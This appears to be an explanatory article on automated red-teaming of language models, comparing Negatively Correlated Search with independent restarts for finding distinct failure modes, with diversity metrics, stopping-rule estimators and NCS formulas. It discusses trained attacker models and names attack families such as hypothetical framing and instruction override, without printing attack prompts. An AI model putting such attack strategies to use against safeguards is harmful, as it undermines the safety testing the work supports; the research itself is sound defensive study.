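# Negatively correlated search and independent restarts for finding distinct failures in red-teaming

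## Red-teaming as a search for different kinds of failure

Red-teaming a language model means trying to make it misbehave, usually before release, so that its developers can fix what goes wrong. People first did this by hand, and still do, but researchers have since automated much of the work by having one language model write tests for another. An automated red team can produce thousands of failures. Very often these are repeats of the same failure, so a developer learns little from them about how many separate problems the model has.

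Numerical optimisation has a similar problem. In 2015 Tang, Yang and Yao proposed Negatively Correlated Search (NCS), which runs several searches in parallel and rewards each for searching where the others do not. A simpler method is to run the searches independently and rely on chance to spread them out. Which method finds more kinds of failure in a language model for the same effort depends on what counts as a "kind of failure" and on how searches get stuck.

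### The red-teaming loop

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) divides red-teaming among three parts. An attacker writes a test prompt, the target model answers it, and a judge decides whether the answer counts as a failure. The judge can be a trained classifier or a simple rule, such as a script that looks for social security numbers. Perez and colleagues generated half a million questions using an attacker with no special training and put them to a 280-billion-parameter chatbot. The judge marked 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive.

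In that experiment, the result of one question did not affect the next. The procedure becomes a search when the scores influence what the attacker tries next. Some searches do this by varying the best prompt so far, and others by retraining the attacker.

Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, documents a loop that retrains the attacker after each round. In every round the attacker writes 16 prompts for each of 96 test goals, 1,536 in all. The target answers them, and the judge marks each answer yes or no. Each prompt's weight is its score minus the average for that goal's 16 prompts, divided by their standard deviation. If four of the sixteen succeed, each success gets a weight of about +1.7 and each miss about −0.6. If all sixteen succeed, or none does, the weights are zero and the attacker learns nothing from that goal. Up to 512 of the weighted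 prompts go into an update meant to make successes more likely and misses less likely, and the updated attacker writes the next round's prompts. The weights don't depend on whether the successful prompts use different ideas or reword the same one.

Reports of red-teaming runs usually lead with the attack success rate, which can mean either the share of test prompts on which the judge records a failure or the share of test goals for which at least one prompt worked. Neither measures how many kinds of failure a run found, and the two can differ widely. At the end of one of Tava's runs, 53% of the prompts succeeded, but at least one of eight attempts succeeded for each of the 26 test goals.

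### Prompts, responses and failure modes

Take a calendar assistant that gives wrong dates. The assistant is invented, but its faults come from research on real models.

One fault is in how the model reads dates. Language models take in text as tokens, short fragments that a program cuts beforehand, and *Date Fragments* (2025) gives the example of 2025-03-14 cut into six pieces that run across the borders between year, month and day. Another fault is in how the model represents the order of time. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bhatia, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on date questions in five languages. In languages with little training data, such as Hausa, badly cut dates were the stronger predictor of errors. In languages with plenty of it, such as English, the stronger predictor was how closely the model's internal representations of successive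 years followed a straight line. These are statistical associations, but they suggest two different causes. The assistant's remaining fault is an outdated idea of what year it is. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) found that models place the present within about a year of the end of their training data, however long ago that was.

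A failing prompt is a question that the assistant gets wrong, and a failing response is the wrong date it gives. A failure mode is a kind of failure with a common cause in the target, and a developer cannot identify it from the prompt or the response alone. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines a failure mode by how the model fails rather than by what the question is about. A question about a date in the Islamic calendar and a question in Hausa about a market day have different subjects but may both fail because the text was split badly. Two English questions about the same meeting may fail for unrelated reasons. An answer that is off by one year could come from an outdated idea of the current date or from a misread digit.

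The distinction matters when somebody tries to repair the assistant. The natural fix for a stale year is to state the current year in the model's instructions. When van Adrichem and colleagues tried this with 351 different years, the models gave the new year in 94.6% of cases when asked directly. The researchers also opened a sentence with a year and checked whether the model continued in the past tense or in the present or future. By that test, the year had changed in only 1.7% of cases. Fine-tuning and direct editing of the model's weights also failed to shift both notions of the year together. The stale year is therefore two faults, and stating the current year in the instructions leaves one of them in place, along with the bad cutting.

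Developers often repair a model by training it on the attacks that a red team has found. In a companion study, *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), Tava argues that an attacker that repeats itself gives the model a narrower range of failures to learn from. *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes an automated red-teaming agent, includes variety among the agent's design goals for much the same reason. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned models on the failures they had discovered, the benefit grew up to 150 or 200 examples, then fell slightly. They suspect that the larger sets concentrated too heavily on a few narrow failures, though they did not test that explanation separately.

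### Why a search for high scores repeats itself

The set of all possible prompts can be pictured as a landscape in which similar prompts are neighbours and height is the judge's score. A search thread is a process that repeatedly proposes a candidate, scores it and decides what to keep. If it keeps only improvements, it climbs until it reaches a local optimum, which is a prompt that no small change improves. Other peaks elsewhere may be just as high. The basin of a peak is the set of starting points from which a search ends there. If the calendar assistant fails on nearly every date in the Islamic calendar, a thread that starts with a question about religious holidays will drift towards those dates and settle there, and it may never find the stale-year failure.

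A thread's sampling distribution is the set of probabilities with which it will propose each possible next candidate. A thread that rewords its best prompt mostly proposes candidates close to that prompt. A trained attacker's distribution initially covers a wide range of prompts it might write, but training on success alone narrows it. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) explain in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* that once the attacker has found a few prompts that work, training reinforces those few, and nothing in the objective rewards finding others that would work just as well. They report that making the attacker's output more random widened its coverage only slightly.

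Tava's records show this pull. New prompts were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed than others if their closest relative in the previous round had succeeded. In the main run, the most common four-word opening appeared in 7 to 16% of prompts during rounds 7 to 11, and in 83 to 88% during rounds 21 to 24. Prompts with other openings still succeeded 52% of the time over the last six rounds, compared with 62% for the most common one. The attacker apparently abandoned the other openings because they were somewhat less successful, which is a poor reason if the aim is to find everything wrong with the target.

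The attacks narrowed sooner when Tava kept the target fixed than in the main run, where the target also learned between rounds. This suggests that the narrowing did not happen because the target closed off the other routes. The evidence is limited because Tava ran each condition only once and did not change the reward to see whether the narrowing would go away.

The usual name for this is mode collapse, the narrowing of a generator's output to a few patterns that score well. (A "mode" here is a peak in the distribution of the generator's output, not a failure mode.) In an early example from Perez and colleagues, the attacker they optimized most strongly for success drew offensive replies with over 40% of its questions, and 78% of those questions contained the same word. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained attackers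 to make a target produce a given sentence. Some of the attackers learned mainly to ask the target to repeat the sentence, which works but teaches a developer almost nothing after the first success.

### Two ways to spend one budget

Independent restarts are search threads that start separately and share no information. They are easy to run in parallel and need no tuning, and a thread that finds a productive area can stay in it. However, several threads may waste effort converging on the same local optimum.

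Penalised threads lose score when they resemble one another. NCS uses this penalty to keep the threads' sampling distributions apart. In red-teaming, *Diversity seeking techniques for red teaming large language model* describes two attackers that train together and earn extra reward for the divergence between their outputs, while Li and colleagues penalise each new attacker for prompts that the earlier ones would have been likely to write. A penalty can reduce duplicated effort, but it can also drive a thread out of an area that still has failures to find, or into prompts that differ only on the surface. With the calendar assistant, it might push one thread from Islamic dates to questions in Hausa, where it finds the bad cutting again.

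The two strategies can be compared fairly only if each search has the same evaluation budget, measured in target queries or total computation. If ten penalised threads get 1,000 queries each, the restarts must get 10,000 queries in total. The choice of unit can affect the result, because measuring how similar the threads are takes extra computation but not necessarily extra queries. Counting queries therefore slightly favours the penalised search. Queries may still be the right unit for a developer who pays for each answer from a commercial model. For someone who runs every model on their own hardware, total computation is the better unit, and it should include training the attackers.

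Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, compared methods with matched query budgets. Their search, which had to meet minimum levels of diversity and coverage across six threat categories, found 47 validated vulnerabilities, against 23 for AdvPrompter, an existing automated method, and 12 for human experts. They set those minimums because a search can reach a high raw count by finding many variants of one failure. However, their system differs from AdvPrompter in many other ways, so the gap between 47 and 23 doesn't measure how much encouraging variety contributed.

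The goal of the search is easier to state than to optimise. Huang and colleagues give one formula, which counts the failing prompts in each failure mode, caps each count at a set number, and adds up the results. Suppose the cap is five and two searches each find 30 failing prompts. A search that finds 28 cases of bad cutting and two of a stale year scores 5 + 2 = 7, while one that finds ten cases of each of the calendar assistant's three faults scores 15.

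### Measuring variety

Applying such a formula requires knowing which failures share a cause, and experimenters rarely know this. They instead use simpler measures of how much a set of texts varies, which can mislead because none of them account for causes.

Mean embedding distance is the average distance in meaning between all pairs of texts in a set. A language encoder turns each text into a vector, and texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The distance between two texts is usually one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is zero if the vectors point the same way and grows as they diverge. In Tava's main run, the average distance between prompts for the same goal fell from 0.211 to 0.109 over 24 rounds. In the three runs of Tava's companion study, the distance fell by 37 to 39%, while the share of goals for which the first attempt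 succeeded rose from under 5% to between 58% and 85%.

Self-BLEU measures how much the texts in a set repeat each other's wording. BLEU, a metric from machine translation, scores how many of a text's word sequences also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU uses the other texts in the set as the references. "What day is 3 May 2031" contains five two-word sequences, and "What day is 9 June 2031" shares two of them. "Name the weekday of 2031-05-03" shares none with the first question, although it asks for the same thing. Hong and colleagues average the score over sequences of two to five words. Perez and colleagues compare each question with 1,000 others and take the highest overlap.

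Word overlap and embedding distance can give different results. Tava's embedding distance roughly halved, while a related measure based on shared three-word sequences stayed within a few percent of its starting value.

The number of clusters comes closest to a count of failure modes. An algorithm groups the vectors of the failing cases, and the experimenter counts the groups. The count depends heavily on the algorithm. Perez and colleagues sorted their roughly 18,000 failing questions with k-means, which needs the number of groups in advance. They set it at 100, so that number was their choice. Huang and colleagues used HDBSCAN, which finds dense regions, excludes outliers as noise and determines the number of groups from the data. They also attached a description of the error to each failing question before computing its vector, so that cases would group by how the target failed as well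 as by topic. With the small open model Llama 3.1 8B as the target, their search and a set of existing benchmarks each yielded about 240 clustered failures, estimated by multiplying the number of clusters by their average size. The benchmark failures formed four clusters, and the search failures formed 19.

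## How many distinct failures independent restarts can find

Suppose each restart ends in one failure mode, and ends in mode k with probability pₖ. If a mode has several peaks in the landscape, pₖ is the chance of starting in any of their basins. pₖ depends on the target, how the search climbs and where the restarts begin, but not on what earlier restarts found, because independent restarts share no information. The average number of distinct modes found therefore depends only on these probabilities and the number of restarts, N.

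### The expected count

One restart misses mode k with probability 1 − pₖ, so N independent restarts all miss it with probability (1 − pₖ)ᴺ. *On Local Optimizers of Acquisition Functions in Bayesian Optimization* (2019) gives the same expression for the chance that N random starts all miss the highest peak of a function. At least one restart therefore finds the mode with probability 1 − (1 − pₖ)ᴺ, and adding this up over the modes gives the expected count:

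expected number of modes = Σₖ [1 − (1 − pₖ)ᴺ]

The addition is valid even though a restart that ends in one mode cannot end in another, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. (Each term has the same form as the chance that at least one of N sampled responses to a question is correct.)

Take an invented target with five failure modes, one of which is much easier to reach than the rest.

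| Chance per restart | Chance of finding the mode in 10 restarts | In 100 restarts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.20 | 89% | over 99.9% |
| 0.06 | 46% | 99.8% |
| 0.03 | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 63% |
| **Expected number of modes** | **2.7** | **4.6** |

If all five modes had the same probability, 0.20, ten restarts would find an average of 4.5 modes and a hundred would find nearly all five. In the uneven case, an average of seven of the first ten restarts find the most common mode, and going from ten restarts to a hundred adds fewer than two modes on average. A 95% chance of finding the rarest mode requires 299 restarts, compared with 14 for any particular mode when all five are equally likely.

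### What a penalty can afford to lose

A penalty on similarity is meant to make the failure modes more equally likely to be found, but it may also push threads into places where the target does not fail. Suppose, in the same invented example, that a penalty makes the five modes equally likely but only a share s of the threads finds any failure. Each mode then has probability s/5 per thread, and ten threads find 5 × [1 − (1 − s/5)¹⁰] modes on average. With s = 1 that is 4.5. It drops to 2.7, the figure for independent restarts, when s is about 0.38, and below that share the developer would find more modes on average without the penalty.

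This calculation assumes that each penalised thread lands on a mode at random. A penalty that sent exactly two threads to each mode would do somewhat better, breaking even at about 32%.

With 100 threads, the break-even point falls to about 12% because most independent restarts by then repeat modes already found. However, even a penalty with no downside would add only 0.4 of a mode to the 4.6 that restarts find. With ten threads, both the possible gain and the damage from failed threads are larger. These figures depend on how uneven the modes were to begin with. If they were already equal, a penalty that spreads threads in this way could only reduce the number of modes found.

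### Estimating what remains unseen

Independent restarts have practical advantages that the expected count does not capture. A crash stops only one thread, and a developer can add more restarts later and pool them with the old ones. The developer can also use the record of these restarts to estimate what the search has missed, without knowing the probabilities pₖ.

The best-known estimate of the chance that the next restart ends in a new mode, called Good-Turing, is the number of modes seen exactly once divided by N, the number of restarts so far. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces it to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. *STADS* (2018) applies it to software testing, by analogy with a biologist who uses a set of catches to estimate how likely the next one is to be an unknown species.

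N restarts find mode k exactly once with probability N × pₖ(1 − pₖ)ᴺ⁻¹. Dividing by N gives pₖ(1 − pₖ)ᴺ⁻¹, the chance that N − 1 restarts miss the mode and the next one finds it. Summing over all modes shows that the estimate equals, on average, the chance that restart N finds a new mode, rather than restart N + 1.

The estimate can be rough for a single record. Suppose ten restarts on the five-mode target end seven times in the most common mode, twice in the second and once in the third. One mode has appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next restart finds a new mode is 1/10, or 10%. The true chance is 4%, the combined probability of the two modes not yet found.

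Boender and Rinnooy Kan, in *Bayesian Stopping Rules for Multistart Global Optimization Methods*, estimate how many optima there are in total. If n searches have found w different optima, their estimate is

w(n − 1) / (n − w − 2)

provided that n is greater than w + 2. They put the chance that the next search finds a new optimum at w(w + 1) / (n(n − 1)). For the record above, with n = 10 and w = 3, the total comes to 5.4 and the chance of something new to 13%.

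These formulas make two assumptions. The first is that each basin's chance of being hit stays the same from trial to trial. The starting points can come from any fixed distribution, which suits red-teaming, where the starting prompts usually come from a language model. The second is that, before the search, the searcher considers every number of optima equally likely and, for a given number, every way of dividing the space among their basins equally likely.

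Because of that second assumption, the estimate depends only on n and w, not on how often each optimum turned up. The estimated total is 6 whether nine searches find three optima three times each or find one optimum seven times and two others once each. But the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next search will find a new optimum is zero in the first case and 22% in the second.

Very small basins can make the Boender and Rinnooy Kan estimate too low. After 100 restarts on the five-mode target, there is a 37% chance that the rarest mode is still missing. If the restarts have found the other four, the estimated total is 4.2, and the formulas give an 82% probability that no mode is missing. Their simplest stopping rule ends the search when the rounded estimate equals the number already found, so it would stop there with one mode undiscovered.

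Boender and Rinnooy Kan found a milder version of this problem when they tried four more elaborate stopping rules on seven standard test functions with 2 to 10 minima. They had to roughly double the number of searches for each additional minimum. On the function with ten minima, only the most demanding rule ran long enough to find one that the others missed, and it then ran for twice as long as necessary.

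Neither estimate applies directly to penalised threads, because the penalty changes the probabilities during the search. If there are only five modes and a perfect penalty sends each of five threads to a different one, every mode appears exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next thread finds a new mode is then 5/5, although none are left to find. With ten threads, two per mode, the Good-Turing estimate is zero, which happens to be correct, but Boender and Rinnooy Kan's formula gives a total of 15 modes. With independent restarts, so few repeats would be good evidence of many unseen modes, but here repeats are few because of the penalty.

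A related problem arises in greybox fuzzing, a software testing method that runs a program on mutated inputs and keeps those that reach new code for further mutation. Because the fuzzer builds on what it has found, its chance of hitting a particular error rises during the campaign. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this adaptive bias and find that it makes estimators designed for unguided testing substantially understate the remaining risk. They say an engineer who trusts such an estimator may stop the campaign orders of magnitude too early, and they developed new estimators for this setting. A penalty based on similarity works differently from a reward for reaching new code, so the error could differ in size and even direction.

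Developers can avoid some repetition without giving up the estimates. Boender and Rinnooy Kan discuss methods that sample starting points as before, group the promising ones into clusters and run only one search per cluster. Since the sampling is the same, their stopping rules still apply, with some adjustments. A developer using penalised threads could also set aside part of the budget for independent restarts and make the estimates from those alone.

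In red-teaming, all of this depends on sorting failures into modes correctly, and the Good-Turing estimate is especially sensitive to failures that appear only once. HDBSCAN, the clustering algorithm that Huang and colleagues used, discards isolated points as noise. A developer who counted only its clusters would leave out the failures that appeared only once, and might conclude that there was nothing left to find.

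### The objection from large problems

Lourenço, Martin and Stützle argue in *Iterated Local Search* that random restart becomes ineffective as problems grow. They consider searches for a low-cost solution, such as a short route through many cities. They report that on typical large problems, independent searches end at costs that average a fixed percentage above the best possible, and that these costs cluster more tightly around the average as the problem grows. Much better solutions exist, but the chance that a random start leads to one shrinks until no realistic number of restarts will find one.

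An alternative to random restart is to alter the solution just found, search again from the altered version, and choose which of the two results to continue from. The search returns to the same solution if the alteration is too small, and becomes random restart if it is too large.

This argument concerns the quality of the best solution, whereas a red team wants to know how many different failures it has found. Restarts with nearly identical scores may have ended in quite different places, and if all of those scores are high enough to count as failures, the bunching does no harm. The argument matters more for failures that few starting points lead to. A failure mode with a probability of 0.0001 per restart has only a 1% chance of being found in 100 restarts. The argument also doesn't support a penalty on similarity in particular, since the method Lourenço and colleagues recommend follows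 a single chain of solutions and has no parallel threads to keep apart.

In *Is perturbation an effective restart strategy?*, Aleti, Wallace and Wagner (2019) dispute even the narrower claim. They say the evidence for altering good solutions is largely anecdotal, and they tested the idea on 14,000 landscapes. On the landscapes where neighbouring solutions had similar scores, altering a local optimum was not an effective way to escape it, even when the alteration was large. They argue that most practical problems have this property, because a small change to a solution usually affects only a few of the terms that make up its score. For example, swapping two links in a route through a hundred cities leaves the other 98 unchanged. They therefore recommend random restart as the default.

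Similar prompts may not produce similar results, since changing one word can change a model's answer completely. Tava found that prompts close to earlier successes succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often, which suggests some similarity between neighbours. However, the attacker was learning from those successes, which may explain part of the difference.

### How uneven trained attackers are

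When the attacker is a model that learns from its successes, each restart means training it again from the beginning. This takes a lot of compute, so the number of restarts, N, is small, and the expected number of distinct failures then depends heavily on whether separate runs find the same failures.

In the first of the two studies, Tava trained the same attacker three times with different random seeds. Each run produced 36,864 attacks and updated the attacker 24 times, and the target also learned between rounds. Embedding distance fell by 37 to 39%, partly because the attacks grew longer and longer texts tend to have more similar vectors. Among attacks of similar length, it fell by 28 to 32%.

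Tava also sorted the successful attacks into seven strategy families by automatically matching each attack to the nearest of seven short descriptions. Two of the families account for most of the change.

| Share of successful attacks | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format transformation, first update | 54% | 70% | 59% |
| Format transformation, last update | 9% | 25% | 19% |
| Hypothetical framing, first update | 18% | 11% | 12% |
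| Hypothetical framing, last update | 79% | 63% | 32% |

Training runs with different seeds ended with the same leading family but different mixes of families. In all three runs, format transformation led at first and hypothetical framing led at the end. The lead changed for good at the seventh update in run 1, and at the seventeenth and eighteenth in the others. By the end, hypothetical framing dominated run 1, where no other family had more than 9% of the successes. Its lead was narrow in run 3, where contextual manipulation had 30% and instruction override 17%. The remaining three families never passed 10% in any run, so repeating the training did not make a neglected strategy prominent.

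If each run counts as a restart that ends in its leading family, the three restarts found only one family, hypothetical framing. This is weak evidence of an uneven distribution, because even if each run had only a 37% chance of ending in that family, all three would do so 5% of the time. Boender and Rinnooy Kan's formula gives no estimate for three searches and one optimum. Counting only the leading family also leaves out most of what run 3 found.

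Nobody checked the family labels by hand, and each family is a way of attacking, which does not necessarily correspond to one fault in the target. The three runs began with the same model and instructions, so they differed only in their random choices and in the training goals drawn for each. Restarts from different models or instructions might have produced more varied results.

An even mix of families does not guarantee variety either. In the follow-up study, Tava reanalysed these runs and found one in which the families became more balanced while attacks within the same family, on the same goal, became more alike. The average distance between those attacks fell from 0.208 to 0.130.

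The follow-up examined six possible causes of the narrowing: the target's adaptation, differences in how well attacks work, the reward, the selection of attacks for training, the size of the updates, and the measure of variety itself. Tava ran three versions of the training from the same seed. One updated both models, one kept the target fixed, and one halved the attacker's learning rate.

The attacker lost variety sooner when its target was fixed than when the target learned too, but the gap had nearly closed by 24 updates. After 12 updates, the attacker kept 49.6% of its starting variety with a fixed target and 89.1% with a learning one. After 24 updates, the figures were 51.9% and 55.2%. Halving the learning rate delayed the loss, but that attacker still lost about 30% of its variety. Selecting attacks for training made almost no difference, because the selected attacks were about as varied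 as the rest.

That leaves the reward as the most likely cause of the narrowing. In the three earlier runs, the successful attacks were more similar to each other than the full set of attacks was at all 72 updates, including the first. An attacker rewarded only for success therefore learns from examples that are already less varied than its own output. Tava concludes that this, together with the persistent advantage of some attack patterns over others, probably drives the narrowing. However, results also varied considerably by chance. Two of the versions had identical configurations for their first two updates but already differed by the second.

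After eight updates of the version in which both models learned, at least one of eight attempts succeeded on 92% of the test goals, and variety was still about 10% above its starting level. Several short runs might therefore find more distinct failures than one long run with the same budget. Tava did not test this, and the period in which attacks are both successful and varied may be shorter when the target is fixed, as it is when a developer tests a finished model.

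Another possible remedy is to make each attacker more random. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried two ways with AdvGRPO, their method for training attackers by reinforcement learning. Both act on the attacker's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over next tokens. One adds a bonus for higher entropy in the first five tokens of an attack, where they expected the choice of strategy to show. The other rescales the training updates to keep entropy roughly constant. They trained one attacker with each method and one with neither, each for 200 steps, and sampled eight attacks per test goal.

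| | Neither | Entropy bonus | Rescaled updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final token entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU (lower means less repetition) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The bonus considerably reduced the overlap in wording and slightly raised the embedding distance. But Bullwinkel and colleagues read the attacks and found that the attacker had mostly made superficial changes to one basic approach. The rescaled updates produced little variation even of that kind. The bonus was also hard to tune, because raising its maximum weight from 0.1 to 0.15 made the attacker incoherent.

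The five-mode example shows why such a remedy helps little. The bonus cut attack success by about an eighth. If it had also made the five modes equally likely, ten restarts would find 4.3 modes, compared with 2.7 without the bonus, and the lower success rate would be well worth accepting. If it leaves the proportions between the modes unchanged, ten restarts find 2.6. Rewording an attack changes the probability of particular prompts without necessarily changing the probability of reaching a different failure.

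Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the variety has to come from a signal about strategy rather than tokens, such as a reward for approaches that differ from earlier ones. They also suggest training the attacker with several sets of instructions, though they did not try this. A developer could combine this with independent restarts by giving each thread its own instructions. The different starting points might spread the threads more evenly across the modes, and the threads still would not need to communicate.

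## How Negatively Correlated Search keeps its threads apart

The threads in NCS share information, and each one adjusts its search based on where the others are likely to search next. Tang, Yang and Yao (2015), in *Negatively Correlated Search*, compare this to a team whose members talk to each other so that no two work on the same part of a task.

Tang and colleagues designed NCS to find one very good solution to a hard problem, and it returns only the best solution that any thread has found. They kept the threads apart so that the search would not get stuck. They thought the method would also suit finding several distinct optima at once, but left that for later work. A red team wants to find several distinct failures, so it matters where every thread ends up.

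### One round of the search

The version of NCS for numerical variables, NCS-C, minimises a function f. Lower values are therefore better, whereas a red team looks for high scores. N threads start at random points, and each round has four steps:

1. Each thread proposes a new solution by adding Gaussian noise to every variable of its current one.
2. The algorithm evaluates f for each proposal.
3. It calculates how far each thread's sampling distribution is from the others', first with the thread at its current solution and then with the thread at its proposal.
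4. Each thread moves to its proposal or stays, depending on both f and the distance.

The threads also adjust the size of their noise at regular intervals. Without the third step, the method would be hill-climbing with N independent restarts. Calculating the distances requires no evaluations of f. With ten threads, the number Tang and colleagues used, each round needs at most 180 distances.

### The distance between two threads

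A thread's sampling distribution is a bell curve centred on its current solution. Its width is the standard deviation of the noise, σ, or the thread's spread. NCS compares two sampling distributions by their Bhattacharyya distance, which is minus the natural logarithm of their overlap. If the candidates x form a discrete set, and two threads propose them with probabilities p(x) and q(x), the distance is

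D(p, q) = −ln Σₓ √(p(x) q(x))

Suppose there are only three candidates, A, B and C. One thread proposes A or B with probability ½ each, and another proposes B or C with probability ½ each. They share only B, so the overlap is √(½ × ½) = ½ and the distance is ln 2, about 0.69. Threads with identical distributions have an overlap of 1 and a distance of zero, while threads with no candidate in common are infinitely far apart.

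For continuous variables, an integral replaces the sum, and for Gaussian distributions the integral has an exact solution. If threads i and j are at xᵢ and xⱼ, with covariance matrices Vᵢ and Vⱼ whose average is V, the distance is

D = ⅛ (xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀ V⁻¹ (xᵢ − xⱼ) + ½ ln [det V / √(det Vᵢ det Vⱼ)]

The first term grows with the gap between the threads, and the second with the difference in the shapes of their distributions. If both threads have the same spread σ in every variable, the second term is zero and the distance is the squared gap divided by 8σ². Where no exact formula exists, Tang and colleagues suggest estimating the overlap from samples, and they list how to do this efficiently as an open problem.

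Tang and colleagues argue that keeping the solutions themselves apart, as older diversity methods do, isn't enough, because what a search tries next depends on its step size as well as its current solution. For example, if two threads are at 0 and 10 with a spread of 1, the Bhattacharyya distance between their distributions is 12.5 and they hardly overlap. With a spread of 10, the distance falls to 0.125 and the overlap rises to 88%.

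If all the spreads are equal and fixed, however, the Bhattacharyya distance is the squared gap multiplied by a constant, so the two approaches rank pairs of threads in the same order. When the spreads differ, the distance can be large even for threads in the same place. In a problem with 30 variables, two threads at the same point with spreads of 1 and 2 have a Bhattacharyya distance of 3.3. Two threads that both have a spread of 1 would need a gap of more than 5 to be that far apart. The wider thread proposes different candidates, but both threads may still be in the same basin.

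### What "Corr" means

NCS rates each thread by its distance to the nearest other thread, a quantity that Tang and colleagues call Corr:

Corr(pᵢ) = the smallest D(pᵢ, pⱼ) over all other threads j

The name is misleading because NCS favors high values of Corr, which is a distance with a minimum of zero and no upper limit. Negative correlation would normally mean a negative value of a correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. The threads' proposals within a round also aren't correlated in the usual sense, since each thread adds its own independent noise.

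The term "negative correlation" has a more literal meaning in negative correlation learning, which Liu and Yao set out in *Ensemble learning via negative correlation* (1999). Yao is also an author of NCS. Negative correlation learning trains several neural networks together and averages their outputs. If network i outputs Fᵢ and the average is F, its training loss is its squared error plus a weighted penalty:

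(Fᵢ − F) × Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Fⱼ − F)

Since deviations from an average add up to zero, this penalty equals −(Fᵢ − F)², so a network lowers its loss by moving its output away from the average. This is useful because errors in opposite directions cancel. If the right answer is 10, two networks that both output 12 have an average of 12, while two that output 8 and 12 have an average of 10, even though each network is off by 2 in both cases.

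An ensemble averages the outputs of its networks, so a network with a large error can still improve the result. NCS doesn't average its threads' solutions, so a thread in an area with no good solutions contributes nothing, however far it is from the others. Tang and colleagues claim only some similarity between the two ideas.

### Deciding whether to move

Values of f and distances are on different scales, so NCS normalises both before comparing them. It first subtracts the lowest value of f found so far by any thread, which ensures that no value is negative. It then divides the thread's two values of f, for the current solution and the proposal, by their sum, and does the same with the two distances. The thread moves to the proposal x′ if

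f(x′) / Corr(p′) < λ

where f(x′) and Corr(p′) are the normalised values for the proposal and λ is a number close to 1.

Suppose a thread is at 2 and the search proposes moving it to 3. Its nearest neighbour is at 0, all spreads are 1, and the best value of f so far is 1.

| | Stay at 2 | Move to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| f | 4 | 5 |
| f minus the best so far | 3 | 4 |
| Normalised f | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Distance to the nearest thread | 0.5 | 1.125 |
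| Normalised distance | 0.31 | 0.69 |

The ratio is 0.57 / 0.69, or about 0.83. With λ = 1, the thread moves to 3, although f gets worse and plain hill-climbing would reject the move.

When λ is exactly 1, the sums used for normalising cancel out, and the thread moves whenever this quantity falls:

(f − best so far) / Corr

In the example, it falls from 3 / 0.5 = 6 to 4 / 1.125 ≈ 3.6. Each thread is therefore still a hill-climber, but the landscape it climbs changes as the other threads move and find better solutions.

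The quantity is zero for a thread that holds the best solution so far, so that thread never leaves for a worse one. Other threads leave their solutions more easily the further those solutions are from the best value. If another thread had already found a solution with f = 3.9, the quantity in the example would rise from 0.2 to about 0.98, and the thread would stay at 2. This suits someone who wants only the best solution, but it suits a red team less, because a red team also wants the lower-scoring failures.

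*Negatively Correlated Search with Asymmetry for Real-Parameter Optimization Problems* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) makes the repulsion one-sided. A thread that searches widely has to keep away from one that searches locally, but not the other way round, so the local thread can go on refining its solution. The paper reports that this variant is more efficient than NCS.

The pressure to separate also weakens with distance. The move from 2 to 3 multiplies the distance by 2.25, which outweighs the one-third increase in the gap between f and the best value so far. A move from 20 to 21 with the same values of f would multiply the distance by only 1.10, and the thread would reject it.

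Not all later descriptions of NCS keep this property. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2020) restate the rule as a sum in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning via Cooperative Coevolutionary Negatively Correlated Search*. For minimisation, their version accepts a proposal if f minus a weight times the distance falls. The move from 2 to 3 then requires a weight above 1.6, but the move from 20 to 21 requires only about 0.2, because the distance grows with the square of the gap. This version pushes hardest on threads that are already far apart, the opposite of the 2015 rule.

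*Calibrating Agent-Based Financial Markets Simulators with Pretrainable Automatic Posterior Transformation-Based Surrogates* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the ratio, but its printed formula has the current solution's f in the numerator instead of the proposal's. This is probably a misprint, because it would make a thread more likely to leave a good solution than a bad one. The 2015 paper is the better source for implementing NCS.

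Tang and colleagues use λ = 1 by default, which gives quality and distance equal emphasis. In NCS-C, they instead draw a new λ each round from a Gaussian distribution with mean 1 and a standard deviation that shrinks from 0.1 to zero over the run. At the start, λ has about a 4% chance of falling below 0.83, in which case the thread in the example stays where it is. They reduce the variation because steps are usually small late in the search, so the ratio is close to 1 for almost every proposal and a small change in λ could reverse the decision.

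### Adjusting the step size

Each thread also adapts its spread σ using the one-fifth success rule. Every ten rounds, it checks whether it accepted more or less than one fifth of its proposals. In Tang and colleagues' formula, the thread divides σ by a parameter r if it accepted more and multiplies σ by r if it accepted less. They set r to 0.99, so each adjustment changes the spread by about 1%, and halving the spread takes about 690 rounds.

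The paper's explanation of the step-size rule contradicts its formula. According to the explanation, frequent acceptance suggests that a thread is close to the best solution and should take smaller steps, while rare acceptance suggests that it is stuck and should take larger ones. With r below 1, the formula instead lengthens the steps when acceptance is frequent and shortens them when it is rare. This matches the usual form of the rule, which lengthens the steps when more than a fifth of them succeed.

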